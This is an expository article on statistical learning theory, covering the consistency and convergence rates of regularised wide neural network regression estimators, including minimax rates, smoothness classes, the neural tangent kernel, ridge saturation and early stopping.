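# Consistency of regularised over-parameterised neural network estimators for smooth targets

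## Regression, consistency and wide neural networks

Regression is the task of predicting a numerical response from input variables, using a sample of past inputs and responses. A regression estimator turns the sample into a prediction function, and it is consistent if that function's error shrinks to zero as the sample grows. Consistency is hard to prove for neural networks because they often have more adjustable weights than there are data points. Schmidt-Hieber (2017), in *Nonparametric regression using deep neural networks with ReLU activation function*, gives the example of the image classifier AlexNet, which has 60 million weights fitted to 1.2 million data points. A network of that size can match every response in its sample exactly, including the noise. Proofs of consistency therefore restrict the fit, which is called regularisation, and assume that the response depends smoothly on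 the inputs.

### The regression problem

Suppose that $(X_1,Y_1),\dots,(X_n,Y_n)$ are independent draws from one unknown distribution, where each input $X_i$ is a vector of $d$ numbers and the response has finite variance. The target, or regression function, is the conditional mean $f^*(x)=\mathbf{E}[Y\mid X=x]$. It is the best possible predictor in mean square, because any function $f$ satisfies

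$$\mathbf{E}|f(X)-Y|^2=\mathbf{E}|f^*(X)-Y|^2+\int |f(x)-f^*(x)|^2\,\rho(dx),$$

where $\rho$ is the distribution of the inputs. To derive the identity, add and subtract $f^*(X)$ inside the square on the left. The cross term averages to zero, since $Y-f^*(X)$ has mean zero at every value of $X$. The first term on the right is noise that no predictor can remove. The second is the L2 error, the squared gap between estimate and target averaged over new inputs.

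An estimator is consistent for a given distribution if its expected L2 error goes to zero as $n$ grows, and universally consistent if this happens for every distribution with finite response variance. Charles Stone proved universal consistency in 1977 for nearest-neighbour estimates, which average the responses at the closest sample points, and it was later proved for many other estimators, as Kohler, Krzyżak and Walk (2005) recount in *Optimal global rates of convergence for nonparametric regression with unbounded data*.

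### Why a rate requires smoothness

Universal consistency does not establish how much data is enough. No estimator's expected L2 error converges at one nontrivial rate for all distributions, a fact that Kohler and colleagues trace to Thomas Cover and Luc Devroye.

A simple construction shows why no bound below 1 on the expected L2 error can hold for every distribution at a given sample size $n$. Divide the input space into $K$ cells of equal probability, and let a fair coin flip set the target to $+1$ or $-1$ on each cell, with no noise. A new input lands in a cell without any data with probability $(1-1/K)^n$. The sample carries no information about the sign there, so every prediction has an expected squared error of at least 1. The expected L2 error is therefore at least about 0.37 when $K=n$ and at least about 0.99 when $K=100n$. Since $K$ can be chosen after $n$, this lower bound can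 be made arbitrarily close to 1 at any sample size.

The full theorems are stronger because they fix the distribution first and then let $n$ grow. Devroye, Györfi and Lugosi (1996), in *Slow Rates of Convergence*, rule out a universal rate for classification, where the response is a label. *A Theory of Universal Learning* (2020) describes the same situation for labels without noise, where some learning rule's error goes to zero for every distribution, but the class of all measurable functions requires arbitrarily slow rates.

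So a rate needs a restriction on the target, and the usual one is smoothness. Write $p=q+s$, where $q$ is a whole number (possibly zero) and $0<s\le 1$. A function has Hölder smoothness $p$, or is $(p,C)$-smooth, if all its partial derivatives of order $q$ exist and

$$|\partial^q f(x)-\partial^q f(z)|\le C\|x-z\|^s\quad\text{for all }x,z.$$

A function with Hölder smoothness $p=1$ changes at a bounded rate, and with $p=2$ its first derivatives do. Sobolev smoothness of order $p$ instead requires the derivatives up to order $p$ to have finite average squares, and is defined through the Fourier transform when $p$ is fractional. Hölder conditions limit how rough a function is at its worst point, while Sobolev conditions limit its average roughness. On an interval around 0, the function $|x|$ has Hölder smoothness 1 because of its kink, but Sobolev smoothness of every order below 3/2.

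The minimax rate of a class is the fastest rate that any estimator can guarantee for the worst target in the class. Stone (1982), in *Optimal Global Rates of Convergence for Nonparametric Regression*, found it for smooth targets. On the unit cube, with an input density bounded above and below and bounded noise variance, the minimax L2 error for $(p,C)$-smooth targets is of order

$$n^{-2p/(2p+d)}.$$

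Stone states the result for the norm, which is the square root of this. Local averaging explains the exponent when $p\le 1$. If the estimate at $x$ averages the responses within distance $h$, smoothness keeps the squared bias below about $C^2h^{2p}$. Roughly $nh^d$ sample points fall in that neighbourhood, so the variance is about $1/(nh^d)$. The squared bias and variance are equal, up to constants, when $h=n^{-1/(2p+d)}$, and both then have the order above. For smoother targets, local polynomials replace local averages.

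The matching lower bound uses the coin-flip construction again, with smooth bumps. Cut the cube into cells of side $h$ and put a bump of height proportional to $h^p$ in each, pointing up or down at random. The evidence about one bump's direction is the sum of its squared heights at the sample points, which is of order $nh^{2p+d}$. With the same choice of $h$, this stays bounded as $n$ grows, so any guess at the direction is wrong with some fixed probability, and the wrong guesses across all the cells add up to an L2 error of order $h^{2p}$. For bounded targets with $p\le1$, Kohler and colleagues replace the restriction to a cube with the assumption that $\|X\|$ has a finite moment of some order above $2p$, and they show that finite moments of order below $2p$ are not enough.

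The dimension matters enormously. Here is the rate for $p=2$, ignoring constants:

| | $d=4$ | $d=40$ |
|---|---|---|
| Minimax L2 rate | $n^{-1/2}$ | $n^{-1/11}$ |
| Value at $n=1{,}000{,}000$ | 0.001 | 0.28 |
| Factor of data needed to halve the error | 4 | 2,048 |
| Factor of data needed to divide it by ten | 100 | 100 billion |

Statisticians call this the curse of dimensionality. In 40 dimensions, the target would need smoothness $p=20$ for the rate to return to $n^{-1/2}$. The rate for a given smoothness and dimension is optimal for the class, so no estimator, neural network or otherwise, can improve on it without a further assumption about the target.

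### Networks and their weights

A shallow network of width $m$ is a function of the form

$$f(x)=a_0+\sum_{k=1}^{m}a_k\,\sigma(w_k\cdot x+b_k).$$

Each term is a neuron, which applies a fixed activation function $\sigma$ to a weighted sum of the inputs. Common choices are the ReLU, $\sigma(z)=\max(z,0)$, and the logistic function, $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$. A deep network with $L$ hidden layers repeats the operation:

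$$h^{(1)}=\sigma(W_1x+b_1),\qquad h^{(l)}=\sigma(W_lh^{(l-1)}+b_l)\ \ (l=2,\dots,L),\qquad f(x)=a\cdot h^{(L)}+a_0,$$

where $\sigma$ acts on each coordinate separately. If every hidden layer has $m$ neurons, the number of weights is

$$(d+1)m+(L-1)(m+1)m+(m+1),$$

a count that Kohler and Langer (2019), in *On the rate of convergence of fully connected deep neural network regression*, use to measure the size of their networks. For a shallow network it comes to $m(d+2)+1$.

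A network is over-parameterised when its number of weights exceeds $n$. With $d=4$ and $n=1{,}000$, this happens at width 167 for a shallow network and at width 21 for a network with three hidden layers. Kohler (2025) explains in *On the rate of convergence of an over-parametrized deep neural network regression* that a network with many more weights than data points can in principle fit all the data exactly, at least if the inputs are distinct. However, the number of weights is a poor measure of complexity. A network with a million neurons is almost flat if its weights are small enough in total, so a limit on the size of the weights can replace a limit on their number.

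### Four sources of error

Regularised estimators usually come from minimising an objective of the form

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n|Y_i-f(X_i)|^2+\lambda J(f),$$

where $J$ measures the size of the weights or of the function, and $\lambda$ is the regularisation strength. Four functions are worth keeping apart. Let $f_\lambda$ be the minimiser with unlimited data and unlimited width, $f_{\lambda,m}$ the minimiser with unlimited data but width $m$, $\hat f_{\lambda,m}$ the minimiser on the actual sample, and $\tilde f$ the network that training in fact produces. Writing $\mathcal{E}(f)$ for the L2 error of $f$,

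$$\mathcal{E}(\tilde f)=\mathcal{E}(f_\lambda)+\big[\mathcal{E}(f_{\lambda,m})-\mathcal{E}(f_\lambda)\big]+\big[\mathcal{E}(\hat f_{\lambda,m})-\mathcal{E}(f_{\lambda,m})\big]+\big[\mathcal{E}(\tilde f)-\mathcal{E}(\hat f_{\lambda,m})\big].$$

The leading term is the regularisation bias, the error that remains when the regularised problem is solved exactly with unlimited data. Next comes the approximation error, the price of a finite width. The difference between sample and population is the estimation error. The final bracket is the effect of the optimisation error, which is itself a gap in the objective: the value that training reaches minus the lowest value available. (The brackets can be negative, but an upper bound on each is all that a proof of consistency needs.)

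A larger $\lambda$ raises the regularisation bias and lowers the estimation error, so $\lambda$ has to go to zero as $n$ grows, but not too fast. A larger $m$ lowers the approximation error but, without a penalty, also tends to raise the estimation error. A penalty can keep the estimation error low even at very large widths, and the theory of regularised wide networks relies on this.

Some estimators stop training early instead of using a penalty. The number of steps $t$ then replaces $\lambda$, and the error from stopping early, which would persist even with unlimited data, counts as regularisation bias. For kernel methods, according to *Towards a Statistical Understanding of Neural Networks* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), training for a time of order $1/\lambda$ yields the same rate as a penalty of strength $\lambda$, except for very smooth targets, where the penalty does worse.

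The target's smoothness mainly affects the regularisation bias and the approximation error. *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) notes that the estimation error has convergence rates that hold for any distribution, while for any fixed sequence of growing function classes the approximation error can shrink arbitrarily slowly without assumptions about the target. The regularisation bias can also shrink arbitrarily slowly without such assumptions, since a vanishing penalty likewise makes more functions available only gradually.

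All three terms have to be controlled. Kohler repeats the mathematician Gitta Kutyniok's point that a theory of deep learning has to treat approximation, generalisation and optimisation together, and observes that well-known proofs that gradient descent minimises the empirical error do not do this. Without regularisation, the resulting networks can predict badly on new data. Published bounds do not always separate the terms cleanly. In *Analysis of the rate of convergence of an over-parametrized deep neural network*, Kohler and Krzyżak (2022) train a network with a penalty on its output weights. Their bound has a term for estimation, a term for approximation, and a third term that is the sum of the squared output weights of a well-approximating network. They attribute the third term to gradient descent, though it has the same form as the penalty.

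### Kernels and the neural tangent kernel

Much of the theory of wide networks relies on comparing them with kernel regression, where all four terms are easier to handle. A kernel is a symmetric function $k(x,x')$ of two inputs whose matrix of values on any finite set of points has no negative eigenvalues. Each kernel has a reproducing kernel Hilbert space $\mathcal{H}$, which consists of linear combinations of the functions $k(x,\cdot)$ and their limits, with an inner product such that $f(x)=\langle f,k(x,\cdot)\rangle_{\mathcal H}$.

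The size of a function in this space is easiest to read from the integral operator

$$(Tf)(x)=\int k(x,x')f(x')\,\rho(dx'),$$

which smooths $f$ by averaging it against the kernel. For a continuous kernel on a bounded, closed domain, $T$ has eigenfunctions $\psi_1,\psi_2,\dots$, orthonormal with respect to $\rho$, and eigenvalues $\mu_1\ge\mu_2\ge\dots$ that fall to zero. If $c_j=\int f\psi_j\,d\rho$ is the $j$-th coefficient of $f$, then

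$$\int f^2\,d\rho=\sum_j c_j^2,\qquad \|f\|_{\mathcal H}^2=\sum_j \frac{c_j^2}{\mu_j}.$$

A function belongs to $\mathcal H$ only if its coefficients are small wherever the eigenvalues are small, and those are typically the rapidly oscillating components. (Replacing $\mu_j$ by $\mu_j^{2r}$ in the second sum gives the source condition with exponent $r$, so that membership of $\mathcal H$ is the case $r=1/2$.)

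Kernel ridge regression takes $J(f)=\|f\|_{\mathcal H}^2$ and has the explicit solution

$$\hat f_\lambda(x)=k(x,\mathbf X)\,(\mathbf K+n\lambda I)^{-1}\mathbf Y,$$

where $\mathbf K$ is the $n\times n$ matrix of kernel values on the sample, $k(x,\mathbf X)$ the row of values between $x$ and the sample, and $\mathbf Y$ the vector of responses. Computing it means solving a linear system, so the optimisation error is zero in exact arithmetic. Kernel gradient flow is the version with early stopping: it runs gradient descent on the squared error in continuous time from the zero function.

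These methods also apply to classical smoothness classes, because a Sobolev space of order above $d/2$ is a reproducing kernel Hilbert space. Li and colleagues show that gradient flow with this space's kernel, stopped at the right time, attains the rate $n^{-2p/(2p+d)}$ for targets of Sobolev smoothness $p$, which is also the minimax rate for that class.

The link to networks comes from linearisation. Let $\theta$ collect all the weights and $\theta_0$ their random starting values. If training moves the weights only slightly, then

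$$f_\theta(x)\approx f_{\theta_0}(x)+\nabla_\theta f_{\theta_0}(x)\cdot(\theta-\theta_0),$$

which is a linear model whose features are the gradients at initialisation. The neural tangent kernel (NTK) is the kernel of that model:

$$k_{\rm NTK}(x,x')=\nabla_\theta f_{\theta_0}(x)\cdot\nabla_\theta f_{\theta_0}(x').$$

For a shallow network with a factor $1/\sqrt m$ in front of the sum, and with $z_k=w_k\cdot x+b_k$ and $z_k'=w_k\cdot x'+b_k$, this works out as

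$$k_{\rm NTK}(x,x')=1+\frac1m\sum_{k=1}^m\Big[\sigma(z_k)\sigma(z_k')+a_k^2\,\sigma'(z_k)\sigma'(z_k')\,(1+x\cdot x')\Big].$$

The sum is an average over independent random neurons, so it converges to a fixed kernel as $m$ grows. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018) introduced this kernel in *Neural Tangent Kernel* and proved that in the infinite-width limit it also stays constant during training. They found that training converges fastest along the components with the largest eigenvalues, and took this as a theoretical reason for early stopping, which can leave the slower components unfitted.

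Li and colleagues report a theorem on finite shallow ReLU networks trained by gradient flow from a suitable initialisation. With probability approaching one as the width grows, the gap between the network and kernel gradient flow is below any chosen tolerance at all inputs and training times at once. As they report it, the theorem requires only a "sufficiently large" width, and whether it describes any network one could build depends heavily on how large that is in terms of $n$. Another limitation is that the features are fixed before the data arrive. In the mean-field regime, which scales wide networks differently, training moves the whole distribution of neurons and changes the features, but the network can no longer be compared with a single fixed kernel.

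### Rates for small or sparse networks

Rates for network regression predate the NTK, and the early ones are for networks with few weights relative to the data. *Approximation and Estimation Bounds for Artificial Neural Networks* (Barron, 1994) considers shallow networks with a sigmoidal activation and targets for which $B=\int\|\omega\|_1|\tilde f(\omega)|\,d\omega$ is finite, where $\tilde f$ is the Fourier transform of the target. For a network of width $m$, the squared approximation error is at most of order $B^2/m$ and the estimation error is of order $(md/n)\log n$. Balancing the two gives a width of about $B\sqrt{n/(d\log n)}$ and a squared L2 error of order $B\sqrt{(d/n)\log n}$. The exponent of $n$ does not depend on $d$, which does not contradict Stone because the class of targets is different. However, the constant $B$ can grow exponentially with $d$. With a million observations,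 $d=4$ and $B=1$, the balanced width is about 135, ignoring constants, which gives about 800 weights.

Deep networks can achieve faster rates for targets composed of simpler functions. If each component function has smoothness $p\ge1$ and takes $K$ arguments, where $p$ and $K$ may differ between components, the rate is the slowest of the $n^{-2p/(2p+K)}$, up to logarithmic factors, and the exponent does not depend on $d$. A sum of 40 one-variable functions with $p=2$ has rate $n^{-4/5}$, against $n^{-1/11}$ for a general function of 40 variables with the same smoothness. Schmidt-Hieber proved this for ReLU networks with depth of order $\log n$ and weights no larger than 1 in absolute value. These networks can have far more potential weights than data points, but only a small number of the weights are allowed to be non-zero. Kohler and Langer removed this sparsity condition and kept the network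 small instead. For a general target with $p=2$ and $d=4$, they use width of order $n^{1/4}$ and depth of order $\log n$, which gives about $n^{1/2}\log n$ weights. Schmidt-Hieber's bound on the number of non-zero weights has the same order in that case.

All three theories assume the estimator is the least-squares minimiser or close to it. The empirical error is a non-convex function of the weights, and a guarantee for its minimiser does not show that gradient descent finds one. Schmidt-Hieber accounts for this with $\Delta_n$, the expected gap between the empirical error of the fitted network and the lowest empirical error in the class. If $\Delta_n$ is no larger than the statistical rate (including its logarithmic factors), the estimator attains that rate. If it is larger, the L2 error is of the same order as $\Delta_n$. He leaves open how fast $\Delta_n$ falls under stochastic gradient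 descent.

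## How smoothness of the target limits regularisation bias

A proof of consistency must show that the regularisation bias vanishes as the regularisation weakens, and a proof of a rate must also show how fast. The later results use two short arguments. The spectral argument expands the target in the eigenfunctions of a kernel and tracks each coefficient separately. The comparison argument compares the penalised solution with a function that is easier to analyse.

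### Ridge regression, one coefficient at a time

Take kernel ridge regression with unlimited data. Apart from the noise, which no choice of $f$ affects, its objective is $\int(f-f^*)^2d\rho+\lambda\|f\|_{\mathcal H}^2$. Write $a_j$ for the coefficients of $f$ and $c_j$ for those of the target. The objective becomes

$$\sum_j\Big[(a_j-c_j)^2+\lambda\frac{a_j^2}{\mu_j}\Big],$$

so each coefficient has its own minimisation problem, with the solution

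$$a_j=\frac{\mu_j}{\mu_j+\lambda}\,c_j.$$

Ridge regularisation, also known as Tikhonov regularisation, therefore shrinks every coefficient, and shrinks it most where the eigenvalue is small. With $\lambda=0.01$, the eigenvalues 1, 0.01 and 0.0001 keep 99%, 50% and 1% of their coefficients. The squared bias is the total of what is missing:

$$\mathcal E(f_\lambda)=\sum_j\Big(\frac{\lambda}{\mu_j+\lambda}\Big)^2c_j^2.$$

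(This assumes that the eigenfunctions with positive eigenvalues span all square-integrable functions. Any part of the target outside their span stays in the error, whatever $\lambda$ is.)

How small the sum is depends on where the target has its weight. The source condition with exponent $r>0$ requires that

$$R^2=\sum_j\frac{c_j^2}{\mu_j^{2r}}<\infty.$$

Since the eigenvalues fall to zero, a larger $r$ forces the coefficients to fall faster. To use the condition, multiply and divide each term of the squared bias by $\mu_j^{2r}$:

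$$\mathcal E(f_\lambda)=\sum_j\frac{c_j^2}{\mu_j^{2r}}\Big(\frac{\mu_j^r\lambda}{\mu_j+\lambda}\Big)^2\le R^2\max_{0<\mu\le\mu_1}\Big(\frac{\mu^r\lambda}{\mu+\lambda}\Big)^2.$$

For $r\le1$, the inequality between weighted geometric and arithmetic means gives $\mu^r\lambda^{1-r}\le r\mu+(1-r)\lambda\le\mu+\lambda$, so the bracket is at most $\lambda^r$. For $r>1$, replacing $\mu+\lambda$ by $\mu$ in the denominator shows that the bracket is at most $\mu_1^{r-1}\lambda$. Both cases fit into one bound,

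$$\mathcal E(f_\lambda)\le C R^2\lambda^{2\min(r,1)},$$

where $C=1$ for $r\le1$ and $C=\mu_1^{2(r-1)}$ for $r>1$. A target in the kernel's Hilbert space ($r=1/2$) has a squared bias of order $\lambda$ or less, and at $r=1$ the order is $\lambda^2$.

### Saturation

Smoothness beyond $r=1$ does not help ridge regression, an effect statisticians call saturation. Any non-zero target has some coefficient $c_j\neq0$, which alone contributes $c_j^2\lambda^2/(\mu_j+\lambda)^2$ to the squared bias, and this term is of order $\lambda^2$. Ridge always removes a fraction of about $\lambda/\mu_j$, even from a coefficient that the data determine very well.

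If $\mu_j$ is of order $j^{-1/\gamma}$ with $0<\gamma<1$, about $\lambda^{-\gamma}$ eigenvalues exceed $\lambda$. Ridge effectively fits that many coefficients, and noise adds an error of order $1/n$ to each. Balancing $\lambda^{2r}$ against $\lambda^{-\gamma}/n$ gives $\lambda=n^{-1/(2r+\gamma)}$ and an L2 error of order $n^{-2r/(2r+\gamma)}$, which is the minimax rate under the source condition. For $r>1$ the minimax rate keeps improving with $r$, but the ridge rate from this calculation stays at $n^{-2/(2+\gamma)}$.

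Li, Zhang and Lin (2024), in *On the Saturation Effect of Kernel Ridge Regression*, proved a decades-old conjecture that the upper bound stops improving because of a limit of ridge regression itself, not a weak proof. Fix any non-zero target with $r\ge1$ and let $\lambda$ go to zero at any rate. If the noise variance stays above some positive level, the error of ridge regression is at least a constant times $n^{-2/(2+\gamma)}$, with probability as close to one as desired for large $n$. The ridge exponent $2/(2+\gamma)$ is always above 2/3 and the minimax exponent is always below 1, so saturation lowers the exponent by less than 1/3.

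The threshold changes when the dimension $d$ grows with the sample size $n$. *On the Saturation Effects of Spectral Algorithms in Large Dimensions* (2025) proves that when $n$ is a fixed power of $d$, ridge regression misses the minimax rate for some of these powers whenever $r>1/2$, while gradient flow attains it for every $r>0$, up to logarithmic factors.

### Why early stopping does not saturate

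With unlimited data, a gradient step of size $\eta$ changes the estimate from $f_k$ to

$$f_{k+1}=f_k-\eta\,T(f_k-f^*),$$

where $T$ is the kernel's integral operator. Since $T$ multiplies the $j$-th coefficient by $\mu_j$, each step multiplies the missing part of that coefficient by $1-\eta\mu_j$. Training that starts from zero and stops after $t$ steps leaves a squared bias of

$$\mathcal E(f_t)=\sum_j(1-\eta\mu_j)^{2t}c_j^2.$$

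If $\eta\le1/\mu_1$, then $0\le1-\eta\mu_j\le e^{-\eta\mu_j}$, and the source condition gives

$$\mathcal E(f_t)\le R^2\max_{\mu>0}\mu^{2r}e^{-2\eta t\mu}=R^2\Big(\frac{r}{e\,\eta t}\Big)^{2r}.$$

The maximum is at $\mu=r/(\eta t)$. This bound holds for every $r>0$, so early stopping does not saturate. It also has the same form as the ridge bound, with $1/(\eta t)$ in place of $\lambda$, so doubling the number of training steps corresponds to halving $\lambda$.

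The two methods differ most on large eigenvalues. Here are the shares of a coefficient that each keeps when $\lambda=0.01$, $\eta=0.5$ and $t=200$, so that $1/(\eta t)=\lambda$:

| Eigenvalue | Ridge keeps | Gradient descent keeps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | all but about $10^{-60}$ |
| 0.01 | 50% | 63% |
| 0.0001 | 1% | 1% |

The drawback of high smoothness is the constant $(r/e)^{2r}$, which exceeds $10^{11}$ at $r=10$. Very large exponents therefore help only when $\eta t$ is large.

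Balancing bias against noise as before gives $\eta t$ of order $n^{1/(2r+\gamma)}$. For $n=1{,}000{,}000$ and $\gamma=1/2$, ignoring constants, this is 10,000 at $r=1/2$ and about 250 at $r=1$, so training can stop earlier when the target is smoother. *Minimax-Optimal Generalization Bounds for Smooth Deep Neural Networks* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a stopping time of this order for wide deep networks.

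Li, Zhang and Lin also compared the two methods in a simulation. Their inputs were uniform on $[0,1]$, the kernel was $\min(x,x')$, which has $\gamma=1/2$, and the noise had standard deviation 0.2. The target $\sqrt2\sin(3\pi x/2)$ is itself an eigenfunction, so it satisfies the source condition for every $r$. They set $\lambda$ proportional to $n^{-1/(2r+1/2)}$ for several assumed values of $r$, stopped gradient flow at time $1/\lambda$, and fitted the exponent at which the L2 error fell over 100 trials per sample size:

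| $r$ assumed in setting $\lambda$ | Exponent for ridge | Exponent for gradient flow |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| 1.25 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| 1.5 | 0.62 | 0.83 |
| 1.75 | 0.54 | 0.85 |

Ridge peaks at 0.80, which equals the theoretical limit $2/(2+\gamma)$. A larger assumed $r$ gives a larger $\lambda$, and ridge then does worse because of its $\lambda^2$ bias, while gradient flow keeps improving.

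Gradient descent avoids saturation in the largest error over all inputs as well as in the average error. Cheng, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Optimal Confidence Band for Kernel Gradient Flow Estimator*, proved that it nearly attains the minimax rate for the largest error for every $r$ above $\gamma/2$, provided the step size is below $1/(2\kappa^2)$, where $\kappa^2$ is an upper bound on $k(x,x)$.

Averaging the iterates brings saturation back, however. The average of $f_0,\dots,f_{t-1}$ leaves the fraction

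$$\frac1t\sum_{k=0}^{t-1}(1-\eta\mu)^k=\frac{1-(1-\eta\mu)^t}{\eta t\mu}$$

of a coefficient missing. For a large eigenvalue this is about $1/(\eta t\mu)$, the same slow decay as ridge's $\lambda/\mu$, because the poor early iterates never leave the average. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Curves of Stochastic Gradient Descent in Kernel Regression*, study stochastic gradient descent that uses each data point once. With a constant step size and averaging it saturates beyond $r=1$, and they show that an exponentially decaying step size avoids this.

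### Comparison with a simpler function

The spectral argument needs an explicit formula for the solution, and a penalised neural network has none. The comparison argument only needs the fact that $f_\lambda$ is a minimiser. Let $J\ge0$ be any penalty. Then every function $g$ satisfies

$$\mathcal E(f_\lambda)+\lambda J(f_\lambda)\le\mathcal E(g)+\lambda J(g).$$

Dropping the second term on the left and choosing the best $g$ gives

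$$\mathcal E(f_\lambda)\le\min_g\big\{\mathcal E(g)+\lambda J(g)\big\}.$$

The inequality requires neither a kernel nor a convex problem. For shallow ReLU networks, $J$ can be the variation norm, the smallest total weight with which a possibly infinite shallow network can represent a function. If $g$ ranges only over networks of width $m$, the same inequality bounds $\mathcal E(f_{\lambda,m})$, which includes both the approximation error and the regularisation bias. If training is imperfect and reaches an objective value within $\delta$ of the minimum, the resulting network satisfies the bound with $\delta$ added on the right.

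Suppose first that the target has finite penalty. Then $g=f^*$ is allowed, and since $\mathcal E(f^*)=0$,

$$\mathcal E(f_\lambda)\le\lambda J(f^*),\qquad J(f_\lambda)\le J(f^*).$$

The second inequality bounds the size of the solution however small $\lambda$ becomes. For kernel ridge regression, the spectral argument at $r=1/2$ gives a bound of $\lambda\|f^*\|_{\mathcal H}^2/4$, so the bound from the comparison argument is only four times larger there. Further smoothness does not improve the rate of the comparison bound, though, because the minimum over $g$ includes the term $\lambda J(g)$, and any $g$ close to a non-zero target has a penalty bounded away from zero. The bound therefore never falls faster than $\lambda$, whereas the true bias of ridge regression can fall as fast as $\lambda^2$.

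If the target has infinite penalty, $g=f^*$ is useless and some compromise has to replace it. Let the penalty be a power of a norm, $J(g)=N(g)^k$, with $k=2$ for a squared norm and $k=1$ for the norm itself. Suppose that for every allowed norm $B$ some function $g$ with $N(g)\le B$ lies within $C B^{-a}$ of the target in the L2 norm. The comparison bound is then

$$\mathcal E(f_\lambda)\le C^2B^{-2a}+\lambda B^k.$$

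Setting the derivative in $B$ to zero gives

$$B=\Big(\frac{2aC^2}{k\lambda}\Big)^{1/(2a+k)},\qquad \mathcal E(f_\lambda)\le C'\lambda^{2a/(2a+k)},$$

where $C'$ does not depend on $\lambda$. For example, let $C=a=1$, $k=2$ and $\lambda=0.0001$. The best allowed norm is 10, the squared distance and the penalty term both equal 0.01, and the bound is 0.02. A target with $J(f^*)=1$ would have a bound of 0.0001 at the same $\lambda$. The exponent $2a/(2a+k)$ is always below 1 and approaches it as $a$ grows.

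The source condition with $r<1/2$ supplies such a compromise for kernels. Let $g$ keep the target's coefficients at eigenvalues of at least $\lambda$ and drop the rest. The dropped part has squared length

$$\sum_{\mu_j<\lambda}c_j^2\le\lambda^{2r}R^2,$$

and the part that remains has squared norm

$$\|g\|_{\mathcal H}^2=\sum_{\mu_j\ge\lambda}\frac{c_j^2}{\mu_j^{2r}}\,\mu_j^{2r-1}\le\lambda^{2r-1}R^2.$$

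The comparison bound is therefore at most $2R^2\lambda^{2r}$, twice the spectral bound. (In the general formula, $a=2r/(1-2r)$ and $k=2$.) So for rough targets the two bounds agree up to a constant, and the spectral bound improves on the comparison bound by more than a constant factor only when $r>1/2$.

Published bounds for estimators without a closed-form solution cover the same range. Kalogridis (2026), in *Generalized nonparametric regression in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, replaces the squared loss with general convex losses, such as the quantile and Huber losses, and obtains a squared bias of order $\lambda^{2r}$ for $r$ up to 1/2. The variance bound does not depend on $r$, so a target outside the kernel's space raises only the bias.

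The comparison argument bounds the error that appears in the objective, which is not always the error of interest. *Provably Efficient Neural Estimation of Structural Equation Model* (Liao, Chen and colleagues, 2020) studies a problem in which the data reveal only an averaged version $Af^*$ of the target, and the objective measures the squared distance between $Af$ and $Af^*$. Comparison with $f^*$ shows that this distance is small, but $f$ may still be far from $f^*$ because $A$ can smooth away large differences. The spectral argument still works. With the L2 norm of $f$ as the penalty, ridge keeps the fraction $\sigma_j^2/(\sigma_j^2+\lambda)$ of the $j$-th coefficient, where $\sigma_j$ is the $j$-th singular value of $A$. The derivation above then holds with $\mu_j=\sigma_j^2$ and gives the bias bound that Liao and colleagues take from the econometrics literature.

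### From the source condition to Sobolev smoothness

The exponent $r$ measures smoothness relative to a kernel. It translates into classical smoothness when the kernel's Hilbert space is a Sobolev space, say of order $\tau>d/2$ on a bounded domain with a smooth boundary. If the input density is bounded above and below, $\mu_j$ is of order $j^{-2\tau/d}$, so $\gamma=d/(2\tau)$. A target of Sobolev smoothness $p$ then has

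$$r=\frac{p}{2\tau},\qquad n^{-2r/(2r+\gamma)}=n^{-2p/(2p+d)}.$$

The kernel's order cancels from the rate. With $d=2$ and $p=2$, a kernel of order 3 gives $r=1/3$ and needs $\lambda$ of order $n^{-1}$, while a kernel of order 6 gives $r=1/6$ and needs $\lambda$ of order $n^{-2}$. Both reach the rate $n^{-2/3}$. A very smooth kernel therefore does not prevent learning a rough target, provided that $\lambda$ is small enough. A kernel that is too rough does limit ridge regression, which saturates at $p=2\tau$.

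The review by Li and colleagues states this correspondence for all positive exponents. On a domain with a boundary, the correspondence needs a qualification, because above $r=1/2$ the source condition can also constrain the target at the edges. For example, one of the test functions that Cheng and colleagues use is $\sqrt2\sin(2\pi x)$ on $[0,1]$, with the kernel $\min(x,x')$. This target has derivatives of every order, but its slope at $x=1$ is not zero, while all the kernel's eigenfunctions have zero slope there. Its coefficients therefore fall only like $j^{-2}$. The eigenvalues also fall like $j^{-2}$, so the sum in the source condition behaves like $\sum_jj^{4r-4}$, which is finite only for $r<3/4$. In their simulations the largest error fell at about $n^{-1/3}$, as the theory predicts for $r=3/4$. An unlimited exponent would have given nearly $n^{-1/2}$.

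A sphere has no boundary, which makes the neural tangent kernel easier to handle. For ReLU networks with inputs on the unit sphere in $d$ dimensions, the decay that Zhang and colleagues quote amounts to $\mu_j$ of order $j^{-d/(d-1)}$. The eigenfunctions are spherical harmonics, which are polynomials that one can group by degree. There are about $\ell^{d-1}$ of them up to degree $\ell$, so the eigenvalue at degree $\ell$ is of order $\ell^{-d}$. Sobolev smoothness $p$ weights the squared coefficients at degree $\ell$ by $\ell^{2p}$, while the source condition weights them by $\ell^{2rd}$. If every eigenvalue is positive, the two match when

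$$r=\frac pd.$$

In 40 dimensions, a target needs 20 derivatives to belong to the NTK's Hilbert space, and 40 before ridge regression saturates. Here is what the bias bound looks like there, ignoring constants:

| Smoothness $p$, with $d=40$ | $r$ | $\lambda^{2r}$ at $\lambda=10^{-6}$ | Factor by which $\lambda$ must fall to halve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1 | $10^{-12}$ | 1.4 |
| 20 | 0.5 | $10^{-6}$ | 2 |
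| 10 | 0.25 | 0.001 | 4 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 1,024 |

For a fixed high dimension and ordinary smoothness, saturation is unlikely to be a problem. The small exponents at the bottom of the table matter far more, and a theorem that requires $r\ge1/2$ for this kernel makes a strong assumption.

### Conventions in the literature

Papers scale the source exponent differently and reuse the same letters for different quantities. Several define the interpolation space $[\mathcal H]^s$ of functions with $\sum_jc_j^2/\mu_j^s<\infty$, so $s=2r$.

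| Work | Source exponent | Its value at $r=1$ | Eigenvalue decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li, Zhang and Lin | $\alpha=2r$ | 2 | $j^{-1/\beta}$ |
| Li and colleagues (review) | $s=2r$ | 2 | $j^{-\beta}$ |
| Cheng and colleagues | $s=2r$ | 2 | $j^{-\beta}$ |
| Zhang and colleagues | $s=2r$ | 2 | $j^{-\alpha}$ |
| Kalogridis | $\beta=2r$ | outside the range | no single form |
| Liao and colleagues | $\beta=2r$ | 2 | none assumed |
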